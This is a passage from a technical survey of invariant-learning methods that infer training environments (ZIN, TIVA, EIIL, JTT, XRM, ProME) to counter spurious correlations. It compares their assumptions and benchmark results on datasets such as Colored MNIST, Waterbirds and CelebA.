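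The proof also assumes, among other things, that adding a second feature never cancels a spurious feature's penalty. The main theorem covers only selecting features from a given list. For linear mixtures of features, Lin and colleagues rely on the number of environments required by the original IRM theorem, so ρ must be able to produce that many suitably different environments. They use two environments by default in their experiments, although they report that changing K made little difference. They have no guarantee for features that a neural network learns.

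Because the first condition must hold for every ρ, ρ can't be given the label, or it could put all the 0s in one environment and all the 1s in the other. The condition also rules out assigning each example to an environment independently, as EIIL does, because this allows the same split. A timestamp accurate to the second may carry a similar risk in a finite dataset. If no two examples share a timestamp, a sufficiently flexible ρ could memorize which timestamps go with which label. The two-layer network that Lin and colleagues use for ρ has only 32 hidden units, which makes this harder.

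### Judging a variable from a causal graph

Checking the first condition directly requires knowing the invariant features. Lin and colleagues suggest drawing a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and checking that the invariant features block every path between Z and the label. They give the time, coordinates and temperature of a photograph as typical candidates for Z.

Suppose we want to use location to split photographs of cows and camels, and shape is the invariant feature. Location is suitable if it affects only the background. The background is then an effect of both location and label, and a shared effect makes its causes informative about each other only if we condition on it. Location can also affect which animals appear, because once we know the shape, location gives no further information about the label. But if annotators in different countries define "cow"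 differently, location influences the label directly and is unsuitable. A caption that somebody wrote after seeing the label is also unsuitable, because it is an effect of the label.

Peters and colleagues allow a split on a direct cause of the label, while Lin and colleagues forbid it. The rules differ because the predictors use different variables. Peters and colleagues compare the label's distribution given all its direct causes, including U if it is one of them. In ZIN, Z is normally not an input to the predictor, so a direct cause in Z provides information about the label that the invariant features lack.

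Lin and colleagues recommend using as much auxiliary information as possible, provided all of it satisfies the first condition. If Z contained both the true environment and the colour in Colored MNIST, for example, ρ could still split the data by colour, and ZIN would reject shape.

### Experiments with ZIN

In the simplest experiment, each example has a time between 0 and 1. The invariant feature agrees with the label 90% of the time throughout. The spurious feature agrees 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. Lin and colleagues gave ZIN the time of each example, but not when the correlation changed. They then tested at four levels of agreement between the spurious feature and the label, the lowest of which was 10%. The lowest accuracy across the four tests was 57.3% for ERM, 85.4% for ZIN and 85.5% for IRM with the true environment labels.

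The task becomes harder when the halves are more alike and the invariant feature is weaker. When the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in one half and 90% in the other, and the invariant feature was right 80% of the time, the worst-case accuracies were 7.6% for ERM, 64.7% for ZIN and 65.3% for IRM. ZIN therefore loses little accuracy by having to find the split itself, but like IRM, it does worse when the environments are similar.

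A version with two spatial coordinates tests the conditions themselves. The spurious correlation changes along the second coordinate but not the first, and the invariant feature is right 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues ran ZIN with five choices of Z:

| Z | Problem with this choice | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | none | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate | none | 78.8% | 77.2% |
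| First coordinate | does not expose the spurious feature | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The input X | makes the invariant feature look unstable | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| X and the label | makes the invariant feature look unstable | 71.1% | 58.9% |

With the first coordinate, ZIN did about as well as ERM, whose worst accuracy was 16.6%. With the input and label, it nearly matched EIIL (71.0% and 58.7%), which fits the claim that EIIL breaks the first condition in the same way. IRM with the true labels of four spatial blocks had a worst accuracy of only 70.0%, below ZIN's. Lin and colleagues suspect this is because some blocks were duplicates, which ZIN merges. But ZIN also beat IRM by two to four points when all four blocks differed, so duplication cannot be the whole explanation.

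The results on real data are less clear-cut. In one experiment, the task is to predict a house's price relative to other houses built in the same year, and Z is the year of construction. The training houses were built from 1900 to 1950 and the test houses after 1950. In the worst test period, the mean squared error was 0.67 for ERM and 0.48 for ZIN. IRM, which used five ten-year segments that the researchers had chosen by hand, did no better than ERM, with an error of 0.68. The correlations need not change at the boundaries between equal segments, even though such segments are an obvious way to divide the years.

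Another experiment uses the celebrity photographs of CelebA. The task is to recognise smiling, in a selection where most of the women smile and most of the men do not. Gender is the spurious feature, and ZIN does not receive it. Instead, Z consists of up to seven other attributes that annotators recorded, such as blond hair, eyeglasses and a big nose. Worst-case accuracy was:

| Method | Worst-case accuracy |
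|---|---|
| ERM | 47.6% |
| ZIN with one attribute | 47.6% |
| ZIN with four attributes | 63.5% |
| ZIN with seven attributes | 67.3% |
| IRM with environments based on gender | 75.0% |

The attributes presumably help because several are related to gender, so splitting by them changes how strongly gender correlates with smiling. At least one of the seven may break the method's rules. Smiling lifts the cheeks, so "high cheekbones" may partly be an effect of the label.

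In the last experiment, a model identifies the type of land cover, such as grassland, from satellite measurements. It trains on locations outside Africa and is tested in Africa. ERM had an accuracy of 58.3% there, compared with 62.5% for ZIN using climate variables and 66.1% for ZIN using latitude and longitude. Lin and colleagues say ZIN scored lower with climate variables because climate contains information about the label. Rainfall helps determine whether forest or grassland grows, so knowing it can still help predict land cover after the model has used the stable part of the satellite data.

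This explanation is plausible, but it should count against location too, because location largely determines climate. Adding climate to ERM's inputs raised its accuracy outside Africa slightly, from 75.9% to 76.6%, but this is not decisive, because a good splitting variable can also improve prediction. In Colored MNIST, for example, knowing the true environment improves prediction because it indicates how reliably colour predicts the label. EIIL, which used no auxiliary information, scored 64.8% in Africa, above ZIN with climate, and Lin and colleagues report no variation between runs for this task.

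### Splits built from a known bias

Sometimes the recorded fact is the suspected spurious feature itself. *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (2021) considers training data in which every picture also has a label for its background. It assumes that the background and the object are correlated but that neither causes the other, for instance because both depend on where the picture was taken. Its method uses the background labels during training to make the model insensitive to the background.

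Such a label is still a poor choice for splitting the data into environments. The place of collection influences both the object and the background, even though the background is not an effect of the object. If the invariant features leave any doubt about the label, the background provides extra information about it, and ZIN's first condition fails. Peters and colleagues' rule does not exclude this case, because it assumes that no such hidden variable exists. To use a known bias with IRM, researchers have to build environments that all contain the bias but differ in how often it agrees with the label.

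Dranker, He and Belinkov tested this approach on natural language inference in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021). In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Models often take shortcuts, since a hypothesis with a negation is more likely to contradict its premise, and one that shares many words with its premise is more likely to follow from it. The researchers ran three experiments, each closer to real conditions than the last, and always trained on two environments with different strengths of bias.

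The most artificial experiment had one-letter sentences, with an extra letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The researchers also flipped about a quarter of the training labels. For testing, they removed this noise and reversed the extra letter's relation to the label. ERM got every test example wrong and IRM got every one right.

The semi-synthetic experiment used SNLI, a large collection of real sentence pairs, and BERT, a pre-trained language model. Dranker and colleagues put an artificial marker word before each hypothesis. The marker agreed with the label in 70% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. When the marker was always wrong at test, ERM scored 79.2% and IRM 83.5%. A model trained without markers scored 88.9%, so IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy that ERM lost. The sentences predict the label with about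 90% accuracy and the marker with only 80%, so a model gains less by relying on the marker than in the toy experiment, and ERM did much better.

The researchers could not choose which examples contained a natural bias, so they measured the bias first. For the bias in the hypothesis, they trained a model on the hypothesis alone. They counted an example as unbiased if this model made no confident prediction, as aligned if it confidently predicted the correct label and as misaligned if it confidently predicted a wrong one. They then drew two environments, with 70% of the biased examples aligned in one and 90% in the other. They did the same for word overlap, using a model trained only on measures of overlap. The table gives accuracy for the hypothesis bias and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for the overlap bias.

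| Test examples | Hypothesis bias, ERM | Hypothesis bias, IRM | Overlap bias, ERM | Overlap bias, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 84.5 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| Aligned | 97.4 | 91.4 | 96.7 | 95.4 |
| Misaligned | 62.6 | 65.1 | 62.7 | 64.1 |

IRM's gains on the misaligned examples were 2.5 points for one bias and 1.5 points for word overlap. For word overlap, the standard deviation of IRM's score across random seeds was 3.9 points, more than twice the gain. On two outside benchmarks for the same kinds of bias, IRM did no better than ERM on one and worse on the other.

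Dranker and colleagues also varied the bias and the amount of data. IRM did best when most examples contained the bias, the bias was strong and the training set was large. With less data, ERM was often better, and some IRM runs collapsed to near-random predictions.

One of their observations suggests a further reason for the small gains. Human annotators agreed with each other much less often on the misaligned examples, so the genuine relation between sentences and label is probably noisier there. The environment with 70% aligned examples has three times the other's share of misaligned ones. The genuine relation would then be weaker in that environment, and IRM could penalize it too. Colored MNIST does not have this problem, because whether colour agrees with the label is independent of shape.

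### Environments from rainfall and time of day

In *CARE*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use recorded conditions to train a system that predicts from a short record of movement whether a pedestrian or cyclist will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. They combined three levels of rainfall with four six-hour periods of the day to define up to twelve environments. For one test, they held out one of the largest environments and trained on the rest.

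The complete system was 80.6% accurate on the held-out environment after full training, compared with 79.4% for the best of the six alternatives. The IRM-style penalty does not seem responsible for the difference, because in a separate test of the components, accuracy there was 76.5% with and without it. Training the system to reconstruct hidden parts of the movement record raised accuracy to 77.9%. Gao and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of invariance, and they used a single random seed.

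A cyclist's decision to turn cannot affect the rain or the time of day, so both satisfy Peters and colleagues' rule. It is less clear whether they expose a spurious feature, since the paper identifies no shortcut in the movement data that changes with the weather. The penalty applies to a preliminary training task in which the system learns to tell altered movement records apart, so it does not compare how movement relates to a person's intention in different conditions.

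Uneven group sizes are another difficulty. Of 28,272 examples, the largest training environment had 4,396 and the smallest had 97. The system trained on batches of 16 examples, so if batches are random, the smallest environment appears in only about one batch in nineteen. Most environments would contribute one or two examples to a batch, which makes each estimate of the penalty very noisy.

### Choosing the variable automatically

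ZIN requires a person to choose Z. TIVA, by Tan and colleagues, instead takes Z from input features that are independent of the label. Under faithfulness, an effect of the label cannot be independent of it, so these features are not effects of the label. By Peters and colleagues' argument, they therefore provide no information about the label once its direct causes are known.

TIVA has two versions. For tables of numbers, it trains a predictor that learns which columns are useful, then uses the remaining columns as Z. For images, it trains networks to split the input into two codes that together can reconstruct it. Another network learns to predict the label from one of the codes, while the splitting networks learn to make that prediction as hard as possible. TIVA uses that code as Z. The rest of the method follows ZIN.

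The table compares worst-case results, except for land cover, where it gives accuracy in Africa. The synthetic tasks are the easier and harder versions of the experiment with time.

| Task | ERM | ZIN | TIVA, selected columns | TIVA, learned code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, easier (accuracy) | 57.3% | 85.4% | 79.6% | 70.8% |
| Synthetic, harder (accuracy) | 7.6% | 64.7% | 34.8% | 34.3% |
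| CelebA (accuracy) | 47.6% | 67.3% | 45.7% | 60.3% |
| Land cover (accuracy) | 58.3% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| House prices (squared error) | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

TIVA beats ZIN on land cover and house prices. In both tasks, however, TIVA's input already includes the information that ZIN uses as Z (location for land cover, year of construction for house prices). TIVA has to learn that this information is useful, but it still depends on someone having recorded it. On CelebA, where TIVA's only input is the images, it does worse than ZIN with seven attributes.

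Independence from the label is a stricter requirement than ZIN's. A location where cows are more common than camels is not independent of the label, yet it can be a good splitting variable if it affects the label only through the animal's shape. A harmful variable can also pass the independence test if a network is free to combine features. In Colored MNIST, shape and colour agree with each other in 67.5% of the pictures with either label, so whether they agree is independent of the label. But if we split the pictures by this agreement, 94.4% of the digits 5 to 9 have the label 1 in one part and 34.6% in the other, the same distortion as in the colour split. The faithfulness assumption excludes such coincidences, but a network that searches for codes independent of the label might still find one.

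Later theoretical work also uses auxiliary information. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) puts ZIN and TIVA into one mathematical framework, describing ZIN's ρ as a search for the environment that causes the greatest variation and TIVA as a method that takes the auxiliary information as an ordinary input. *Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) studies data from several environments in which the relevant factors are hidden and must be estimated. Its bound on the prediction error has a separate term for mistakes in identifying the invariant factors from auxiliary labels. It also finds that these labels can make predictions less variable.

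### How much causal knowledge the choice requires

In presenting TIVA, Tan and colleagues object that choosing Z for ZIN requires causal knowledge, but people use invariant learning because they do not know which relations are causal. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* adds that for graph data, such as molecules, auxiliary information is often unavailable or expensive, and that nobody can verify the requirements without further assumptions.

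Lin and colleagues reply that their method requires less information than a full set of environment labels, and that suitable information is often easy to obtain. A researcher who splits photographs by date needs only a reason to believe that the date affects the label through the animal alone. They do not have to know that grass is the spurious feature, or when the share of cows on grass changed. The assumption about the date can be much easier to defend than a claim about which parts of an image are causal.

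Recorded environment labels do not avoid the problem either, because anyone who uses them assumes that the target variable depends on its causes in the same way in every environment.

ZIN needs a stronger form of this assumption. With fixed environment labels, the relation has to be stable across one partition, whereas ZIN searches all the partitions that Z allows for the one that makes the features look least stable. If Z includes the date, the hospital and the scanner model, the relation has to be stable across every combination of them. Adding variables makes it more likely that some split exposes each spurious feature, but also that some split makes a genuine relation look unstable. The second condition is harder to justify in advance than the first. Timing can rule out that a variable is an effect of the label, but knowing that a variable exposes every spurious feature requires knowing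 what those features are.

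## Splitting a dataset by a model's mistakes

If nobody recorded a date, place or any other condition, a dataset can only be split using its inputs and labels. The best-known method starts with a model that has learned a spurious correlation. For example, an ordinary classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will usually misclassify cows without grass and grass without cows, and get most other pictures right. Splitting the pictures by whether the model classified them correctly therefore roughly separates those where the correlation holds from those where it fails, without anyone having to identify the correlation first.

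Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, turned this idea into EIIL, the method that succeeded on Colored MNIST and failed on MCOLOR. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model Φ̃, usually by ERM on the pooled data.
2. Hold the reference model fixed. Give each example a probability of belonging to environment 1 or environment 2, and adjust these probabilities until the IRM penalty is as large as possible.
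3. Draw a definite environment for each example from its probabilities, then train a new model from scratch with an invariant method.

IRM takes the environments as given and looks for a model with a small penalty. Step 2 reverses this: it takes the model as given and looks for environments on which its penalty is large. In symbols, EIIL solves

maximize Σₑ ‖∇_w R̃ᵉ(w·Φ̃) at w = 1‖ over q

where R̃ᵉ(Φ̃) = (1/n) · Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ)

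Here qᵢ(e) is the probability that example i belongs to environment e. The gradient is the one in IRMv1's penalty. The objective has no term for accuracy because the reference model no longer changes. Unlike ZIN, EIIL can assign each example separately and use its label.

### Why the penalty sorts by mistakes

For a task with two classes and a model that outputs a single score, we can work out the best split by hand. Let f be the score, positive when the model predicts class 1, and let σ(f) be the probability it gives to that class. With cross-entropy loss, one example contributes

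(σ(f) − y) · f

to the gradient. This is negative whenever the model is right, because more confidence would then lower the loss, and positive whenever it is wrong. In an environment that contains both kinds of example, the contributions partly cancel. The penalty is largest when nothing cancels, which means all the correct predictions are in one environment and all the mistakes in the other. This holds for any reference model of this kind, whether it relies on a spurious feature or not.

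Suppose the reference model for Colored MNIST uses only colour and is 85% confident each time, as it should be on the pooled data. Its score is then 1.73 for red and −1.73 for green. A picture whose colour matches its label contributes −0.26 and one whose colour doesn't contributes 1.47. With unlimited data, the penalties for four possible partitions are:

| Partition | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Colour matches the label / does not match | 0.44 |
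| The two original training environments | 0.09 |
| Random halves | 0 |
| Label 1 / label 0 | 0 |

Creager and colleagues make a similar comparison by measuring how much the expected label for a given colour differs between environments, on average. The difference is 0.1 for the original environments and 1, the largest possible value, when the data are split by whether colour and label agree.

Creager and colleagues also describe a simpler variant for large datasets, which sorts the examples into bins by the reference model's output and then separates the two labels within each bin. The expected label in a bin is then 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, the largest possible difference. But the variant doesn't specify how to combine the bins. Putting label 1 in the same environment for every bin splits the dataset by label, and no feature can look invariant across that split. To split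 by the model's mistakes instead, the label that the model predicts must go to the same environment in every bin. When they tried the variant on 269,038 online comments, it consistently produced the split by mistakes, so they skipped the bins and sorted the comments by error directly.

### The split on Colored MNIST and MCOLOR

Shape is equally accurate whether or not colour matches the label. In the pooled data, shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of pictures, and shape alone matches in 11.25%. Colour matches in 85% of pictures, so shape's accuracy is 0.6375 / 0.85 = 75% among those pictures and 0.1125 / 0.15 = 75% among the rest.

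| | Environment 1: colour matches | Environment 2: colour does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 85% | 15% |
| Accuracy of colour | 100% | 0% |
| Accuracy of shape | 75% | 75% |

Shape satisfies the invariance condition, and colour violates it as much as any feature can. A rule that combines shape and colour also violates it, because once the colour is known, the environment determines the label. Colour's accuracy differs much more between these environments than between the original ones, where it was 80% and 90%. In the earlier calculation with ZIN's penalty, the weight λ had to exceed about 24 for shape to have the lowest total, whereas with this split about 0.6 is enough.

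The calculation used only the pooled distribution, which is the same for MCOLOR. A reference model that uses colour therefore produces the same table, and the invariant method again keeps shape and discards colour. EIIL failed on MCOLOR because colour is the lasting feature there. The stronger contrast does not help, because it makes the method choose the wrong feature just as decisively.

### What EIIL achieved

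Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on Colored MNIST with IRM as the final step. On Waterbirds and CivilComments they used GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced along with Waterbirds. GroupDRO trains a model to reduce the loss on whichever group's loss is currently highest. The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and models tend to do badly on comments that mention certain demographic groups. The last column shows results for a method that received the original environment or group labels.

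| Dataset and measure | ERM | EIIL | With given labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (GroupDRO) |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (GroupDRO) |

Surprisingly, inferred environments did better than the real ones on Colored MNIST, plausibly because of their stronger contrast. However, the lead of 2.9 points is about as large as the variation between runs, and Lin and colleagues found a lead of less than one point when they repeated the comparison.

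On Waterbirds, EIIL inferred environments close to the desired split, with most of the 240 training images in which the bird and background don't match in the same environment. Training GroupDRO on these environments raised worst-group accuracy by 18 points and lowered average accuracy by less than half a point. This result supports the inferred partition but not invariant learning, because GroupDRO doesn't look for invariant relations. It only needs the rare images to be in a separate group so that it can give them more weight.

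The CivilComments result doesn't support even that. According to the appendix, Creager and colleagues chose the reference model by the final model's performance on validation data, and this selected a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same answer. Its mistakes are all the comments of the other class, so EIIL split the data by label and GroupDRO balanced toxic comments against harmless ones. That may help when one class is rare, but it does not involve finding a spurious correlation.

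A fourth experiment used IRM on census records instead of digits, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Creager and colleagues resampled the records so that race and sex together predicted the answer with 94% accuracy in training and 6% at test. Test accuracy was 31.1% for ERM, 78.8% for EIIL, and 61.3% for a competing method that gives more weight to examples with high loss. Each method was allowed 20 evaluations on the test data to choose its settings, so all three scores are too high, as the paper acknowledges. The experiment's design also ensures that an ordinary model will tend to rely on the spurious feature.

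### When the first model learns the right feature

EIIL needs a first model that relies on the spurious feature. Creager (2023) says in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* that, insofar as standard training tends to learn spurious features, one can use that tendency to search for partitions. If the first model relies on the lasting feature instead, EIIL steers the final model away from that feature just as efficiently.

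Creager and colleagues demonstrated this by changing the label noise in Colored MNIST, which is normally 25%. Colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the pooled training pictures however many labels are flipped, because the colours depend on the final labels, whereas shape disagrees in as many pictures as there are flipped labels. They found three ranges:

- Above 20% noise, EIIL matched or beat IRM with the original environments.
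- Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ERM.
- Below 10%, ERM did well and EIIL failed.

Suppose 5% of the labels are flipped. Shape matches the label 95% of the time and colour 85%, so ERM relies more on shape. If the reference model uses shape alone, its mistakes are exactly the pictures with flipped labels. Splitting on those mistakes makes shape right 100% of the time in one inferred environment and never in the other, while colour is right 85% of the time in both. IRM therefore treats colour as the invariant feature, and EIIL's final model fails when the colours reverse, even though the reference model would not have.

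To confirm the source of the problem, Creager and colleagues replaced the trained reference model with a hand-written one that uses only colour. EIIL then did well at every noise level, but writing such a model requires already knowing which feature is spurious.

The noise level matters here because it determines which feature predicts better after training. EIIL can also make use of the order in which a network learns. On Waterbirds, an ERM network trained for 300 epochs (passes through the data) classified 100.0% of the training images correctly, which leaves practically no mistakes to sort by. Creager and colleagues used a network trained for a single epoch and found that longer training made EIIL worse. They suspect, but did not test directly, that the network learns the background first, because colours and textures are easy to compute, and the birds later.

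Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for it in *ProME*. After five epochs of ordinary training, they split the Waterbirds training images at the median by how well the network's features supported each label. The split picked out images whose background conflicts with the bird with a balanced accuracy of 0.74. A median split can reach at most 0.76 here, because half of all the images must be on each side and very few of them conflict. A score of 0.74 means that about 95% of the conflicting images were in the half with weaker support. The makers of Waterbirds pasted the birds onto their backgrounds, so the conflicting images should not be much harder in other ways, and the network had evidently come to rely on the background.

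The order is different in some cases. Colour is easy to learn in MCOLOR too, but there it is the feature to keep. In the example of ripe and unripe tomatoes, a method that treats whatever a network learns first as spurious would teach it to ignore redness. In natural photographs, a model can also make mistakes for reasons other than the background, such as blur, an animal that is only half visible or a wrong label. If these photographs end up in the environment of mistakes, the animal's shape also predicts the label less well there, and an invariant method may penalize shape along with the background.

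### Methods that reweight the mistakes

Learning from Failure (LfF; Nam et al., 2020) uses one model's mistakes to train another, without constructing environments for an invariant learner. The two models are trained side by side. The first is biased by a modified loss that encourages it to use simple features. The second gives an example more weight when the first model's loss on it is high relative to the second's, so it concentrates on the examples the biased model fits poorly.

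Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, is closer to EIIL. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, then trains a second model in which the training examples the first got wrong count several times as much as the others. Creager and colleagues note that JTT's first stage is the same as EIIL's simple split by error. The second stage differs because JTT minimizes a weighted average loss without enforcing invariance.

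In Colored MNIST, a first model that uses colour is wrong on 15% of the pooled examples. Giving each of these mistakes a weight of 85/15, or about 5.7, makes colour right for exactly half of the weighted data, so it no longer predicts the label, while shape is still right 75% of the time. If the weight is below about 1.9, colour is still the better predictor. If it is above 17, colour is again the better predictor, but in reverse, because the label is usually the opposite of what the colour suggests. The right range depends on how common the mistakes are and how strong the lasting feature is, and JTT is given neither. According to Creager and colleagues, JTT chooses the weight by trying several values and comparing the results on validation data with group labels.

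### Group labels in the validation data

These methods train without group labels, and papers present them as methods for data without such labels, but tuning them usually requires those labels. Someone has to decide when to stop training the first model, how much weight to give its mistakes and how strongly to penalize. Average accuracy is a poor guide to these choices because it favours models that do well on the common groups. The usual solution is to compute worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires labelling the spurious feature of every validation example. In Creager and colleagues' experiments, group information entered through the choice of the constant classifier for CivilComments and, for Waterbirds, through GroupDRO settings that earlier researchers had tuned on less imbalanced validation data.

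*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) shows how much worst-group accuracy depends on these labels. On Waterbirds, splitting the data by a first model's errors and then applying GroupDRO gave a worst-group accuracy of 79% if the first model stopped training at exactly the right moment. Without exact early stopping, it fell to 68%, not far above ERM's 61%.

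They also collected published results for each method with and without group labels in the validation data. CelebA is here the hair-colour task, and MultiNLI is a set of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The table gives worst-group accuracy, first with the labels and then without:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfF | 78.0 → 75.0 | 77.2 → 53.0 | 70.2 → 57.3 | 50.3 → 42.2 |
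| EIIL | 78.7 → 64.5 | 77.8 → 41.7 | 70.0 → 64.7 | 67.0 → not reported |
| JTT | 86.7 → 71.2 | 81.1 → 48.3 | 72.6 → 65.1 | 64.3 → 51.0 |

Every score falls, and some fall by more than 30 points. Pezeshki and colleagues' ERM models, also tuned without group labels, scored 70.4, 63.3, 70.7 and 66.7 on the four datasets. EIIL scored below ERM on all three datasets for which it has a result, and JTT scored below ERM on three of the four. The numbers come from different papers, so small differences mean little, but a drop from 81.1 to 48.3 is too big to dismiss.

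Pezeshki and colleagues think relying on such a validation set defeats the purpose of inferring environments. They add that anyone with a small labelled set can use it more directly by retraining the last layer of an ordinary network on it, which already gives some of the best worst-group results.

### XRM

Pezeshki and colleagues designed XRM, short for cross-risk minimization, to infer a partition without any group labels, including for tuning. Its main idea is to judge each example by a model that has not trained on it. A network can memorize that one particular picture of a waterbird on land is a waterbird, which hides the fact that it relies on the background. It can't do this for a picture it has never seen. The steps are as follows:

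1. Divide the training data into two random halves and start two identical networks, the twins. Each twin trains on one half only.
2. At every training step, also ask each twin about the other's half. Every training example now has a prediction from a network that has not trained on it.
3. If that prediction is a confident mistake, replace the example's label with the mistaken one, with a probability that grows with the confidence. From then on, the twin that trains on the example learns the wrong label.
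4. Repeat the whole procedure with different settings and keep the pair of twins with the largest number of changed labels at the end.
5. Return to the original labels. An example goes into one environment if either twin gets it wrong and into the other if both get it right.
6. Train a separate model on this partition with a method such as GroupDRO, using each combination of label and inferred environment as a group.

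For c classes, the probability in step 3 is

(p − 1/c) · c/(c − 1)

where p is the confidence of the twin that hasn't trained on the example. With two classes this is 2p − 1. Suppose one twin has never seen a certain picture of a waterbird on land and is 90% sure that it shows a landbird. The label then changes to "landbird" with a probability of 80%, and the other twin trains on a picture in which background and label agree. At a confidence of 50%, which is typical of untrained networks, the probability is zero, so random early mistakes have little effect.

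The twins can be taught wrong labels because they are not the model people will use. An ERM model correctly classifies roughly half the Waterbirds images in which bird and background disagree, so a split by its mistakes would leave such images on both sides. Changing the labels removes the exceptions that would teach the twins about birds. The twins then depend more on the background, make more confident mistakes on the remaining exceptions and change more labels. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. On Waterbirds, almost all the changed labels belonged to the two groups in which bird and background disagree, and the number of changes levelled off by itself, so nobody had to choose when to stop.

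With GroupDRO as the final step, the worst-group accuracies were:

| Source of the groups | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels only | 71.7 | 67.8 | 68.9 | 65.5 | 68.5 |
| XRM | 86.1 | 88.5 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 79.4 |
| Human annotations | 88.0 | 88.7 | 75.3 | 73.7 | 81.4 |

The paper's text gives averages of 80.4 for XRM and 80.6 for human annotations, which don't match its tables. XRM recovers most of the benefit of human annotations and needs no more computing time than one ordinary training run. BAM, another method that amplifies a first model's bias, also recovers most of the benefit, averaging 79.8 without group labels in the same paper, although Pezeshki and colleagues don't mention it when they discuss the results.

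XRM's advantage is clearest on Colored MNIST, where GroupDRO scored 10.2% with the original environments and 69.5% with XRM's. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both original environments, so minimizing the worse of the two losses still favours colour, as Arjovsky and colleagues had argued in general. XRM isolates the pictures whose colour points to the wrong label, and a model that relies on colour misclassifies all of them.

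XRM's groups do not improve accuracy on every dataset. On a set of photographs with altered backgrounds, GroupDRO scored 75.5% with XRM's groups and 78.4% with class labels alone. In a test on new camera-trap locations, the worst accuracy was 34.6% for ERM. An alignment method called CORAL reached 37.2% with the recorded locations and 38.0% with XRM's inferred environments.

Pezeshki and colleagues also applied XRM to CIFAR-10, which has no environment labels. The aeroplanes that the twins classified correctly were mostly against blue skies and the deer mostly on green landscapes, while the misclassified ones had less typical surroundings. This suggests that an apparently uniform dataset contains usable variation in background. But the evidence comes from a selection of pictures, and without a test set in which the backgrounds change, nobody can tell whether the partition would produce a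 better model.

### What XRM still assumes

XRM removes the need for group labels but not the need for an assumption. Its twins absorb whatever is easiest to learn, and it treats that as spurious. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST, which differ in whether shape or colour is the invariant feature and in which of them predicts the label better in training. The accuracies at test were:

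| Invariant feature | Better predictor in training | ERM | XRM with GroupDRO | Invariant feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape (Colored MNIST) | colour | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape | shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | shape | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| Colour (MCOLOR) | colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM beats ERM when shape is the feature to keep, but does worse than ERM when colour is. In the second row, shape is more predictive than colour, as it was when EIIL failed at low noise. XRM still succeeds there, presumably because colour is easier to learn even when it is less predictive. So XRM relies on the spurious feature being easier to learn, while EIIL with a fully trained reference model relies on it being more predictive.

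The scores for MCOLOR need some caution. Its pooled data have the same distribution as Colored MNIST's, yet ERM scores 85% on MCOLOR and 37% on Colored MNIST. ERM can reach 85% only by following colour almost every time, and a model that did so would score about 10% on Colored MNIST. Something other than the pooled data must have influenced which models the researchers ended up with, perhaps how they chose the settings. For the same reason, XRM's 57% on MCOLOR doesn't show that its failure is less severe than EIIL's.

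Pezeshki and colleagues accept the limitation, writing that one could never know from the training data alone whether to apply ERM or XRM to such a pair of datasets. They recommend XRM when we want a model to ignore the feature it learns fastest. Deciding whether we want this takes a judgement about the task, and that judgement supplies the information that the pooled data lacks.

### Taking the partition from the model in training

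In EIIL and XRM, one model produces the partition and another trains on it. The partition reflects the first model's weaknesses, and the second may have different ones. ProME, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, takes both from the same network. After a short period of ordinary training, it averages the network's features over each class to get a typical example, or prototype. It then gives each training example a margin,

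s = cos(φ(x), μ_y) − cos(φ(x), μ_other)

Here φ(x) is the example's feature vector, μ_y is the prototype of its own class, μ_other is the prototype of the other class, and the cosine measures the similarity of two vectors. If the network's features mostly describe the background, a waterbird on land has a low or negative margin because its features are then close to the landbird prototype. The half of the examples with lower margins forms one environment, and the rest form the other. The same network continues training with IRMv1's penalty and another penalty on differences in loss between the environments.

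Splitting at the median always gives two environments of equal size, but most examples in the lower half are ordinary. If the margins in Colored MNIST depended only on colour, colour would predict the label correctly for 70% of the lower half and 100% of the upper half, a weaker contrast than EIIL's 0% and 100%.

The standard version of ProME computes the partition once, after the initial training, and keeps it. A variant called ProME-Refresh updates it at regular intervals while the network trains. Creager and colleagues had tried a similar method, which alternated between updating the model and updating the partition, and saw no benefit. They also pointed out a conceptual problem with this method, since the final model should be invariant across all the partitions found along the way, not just the last.

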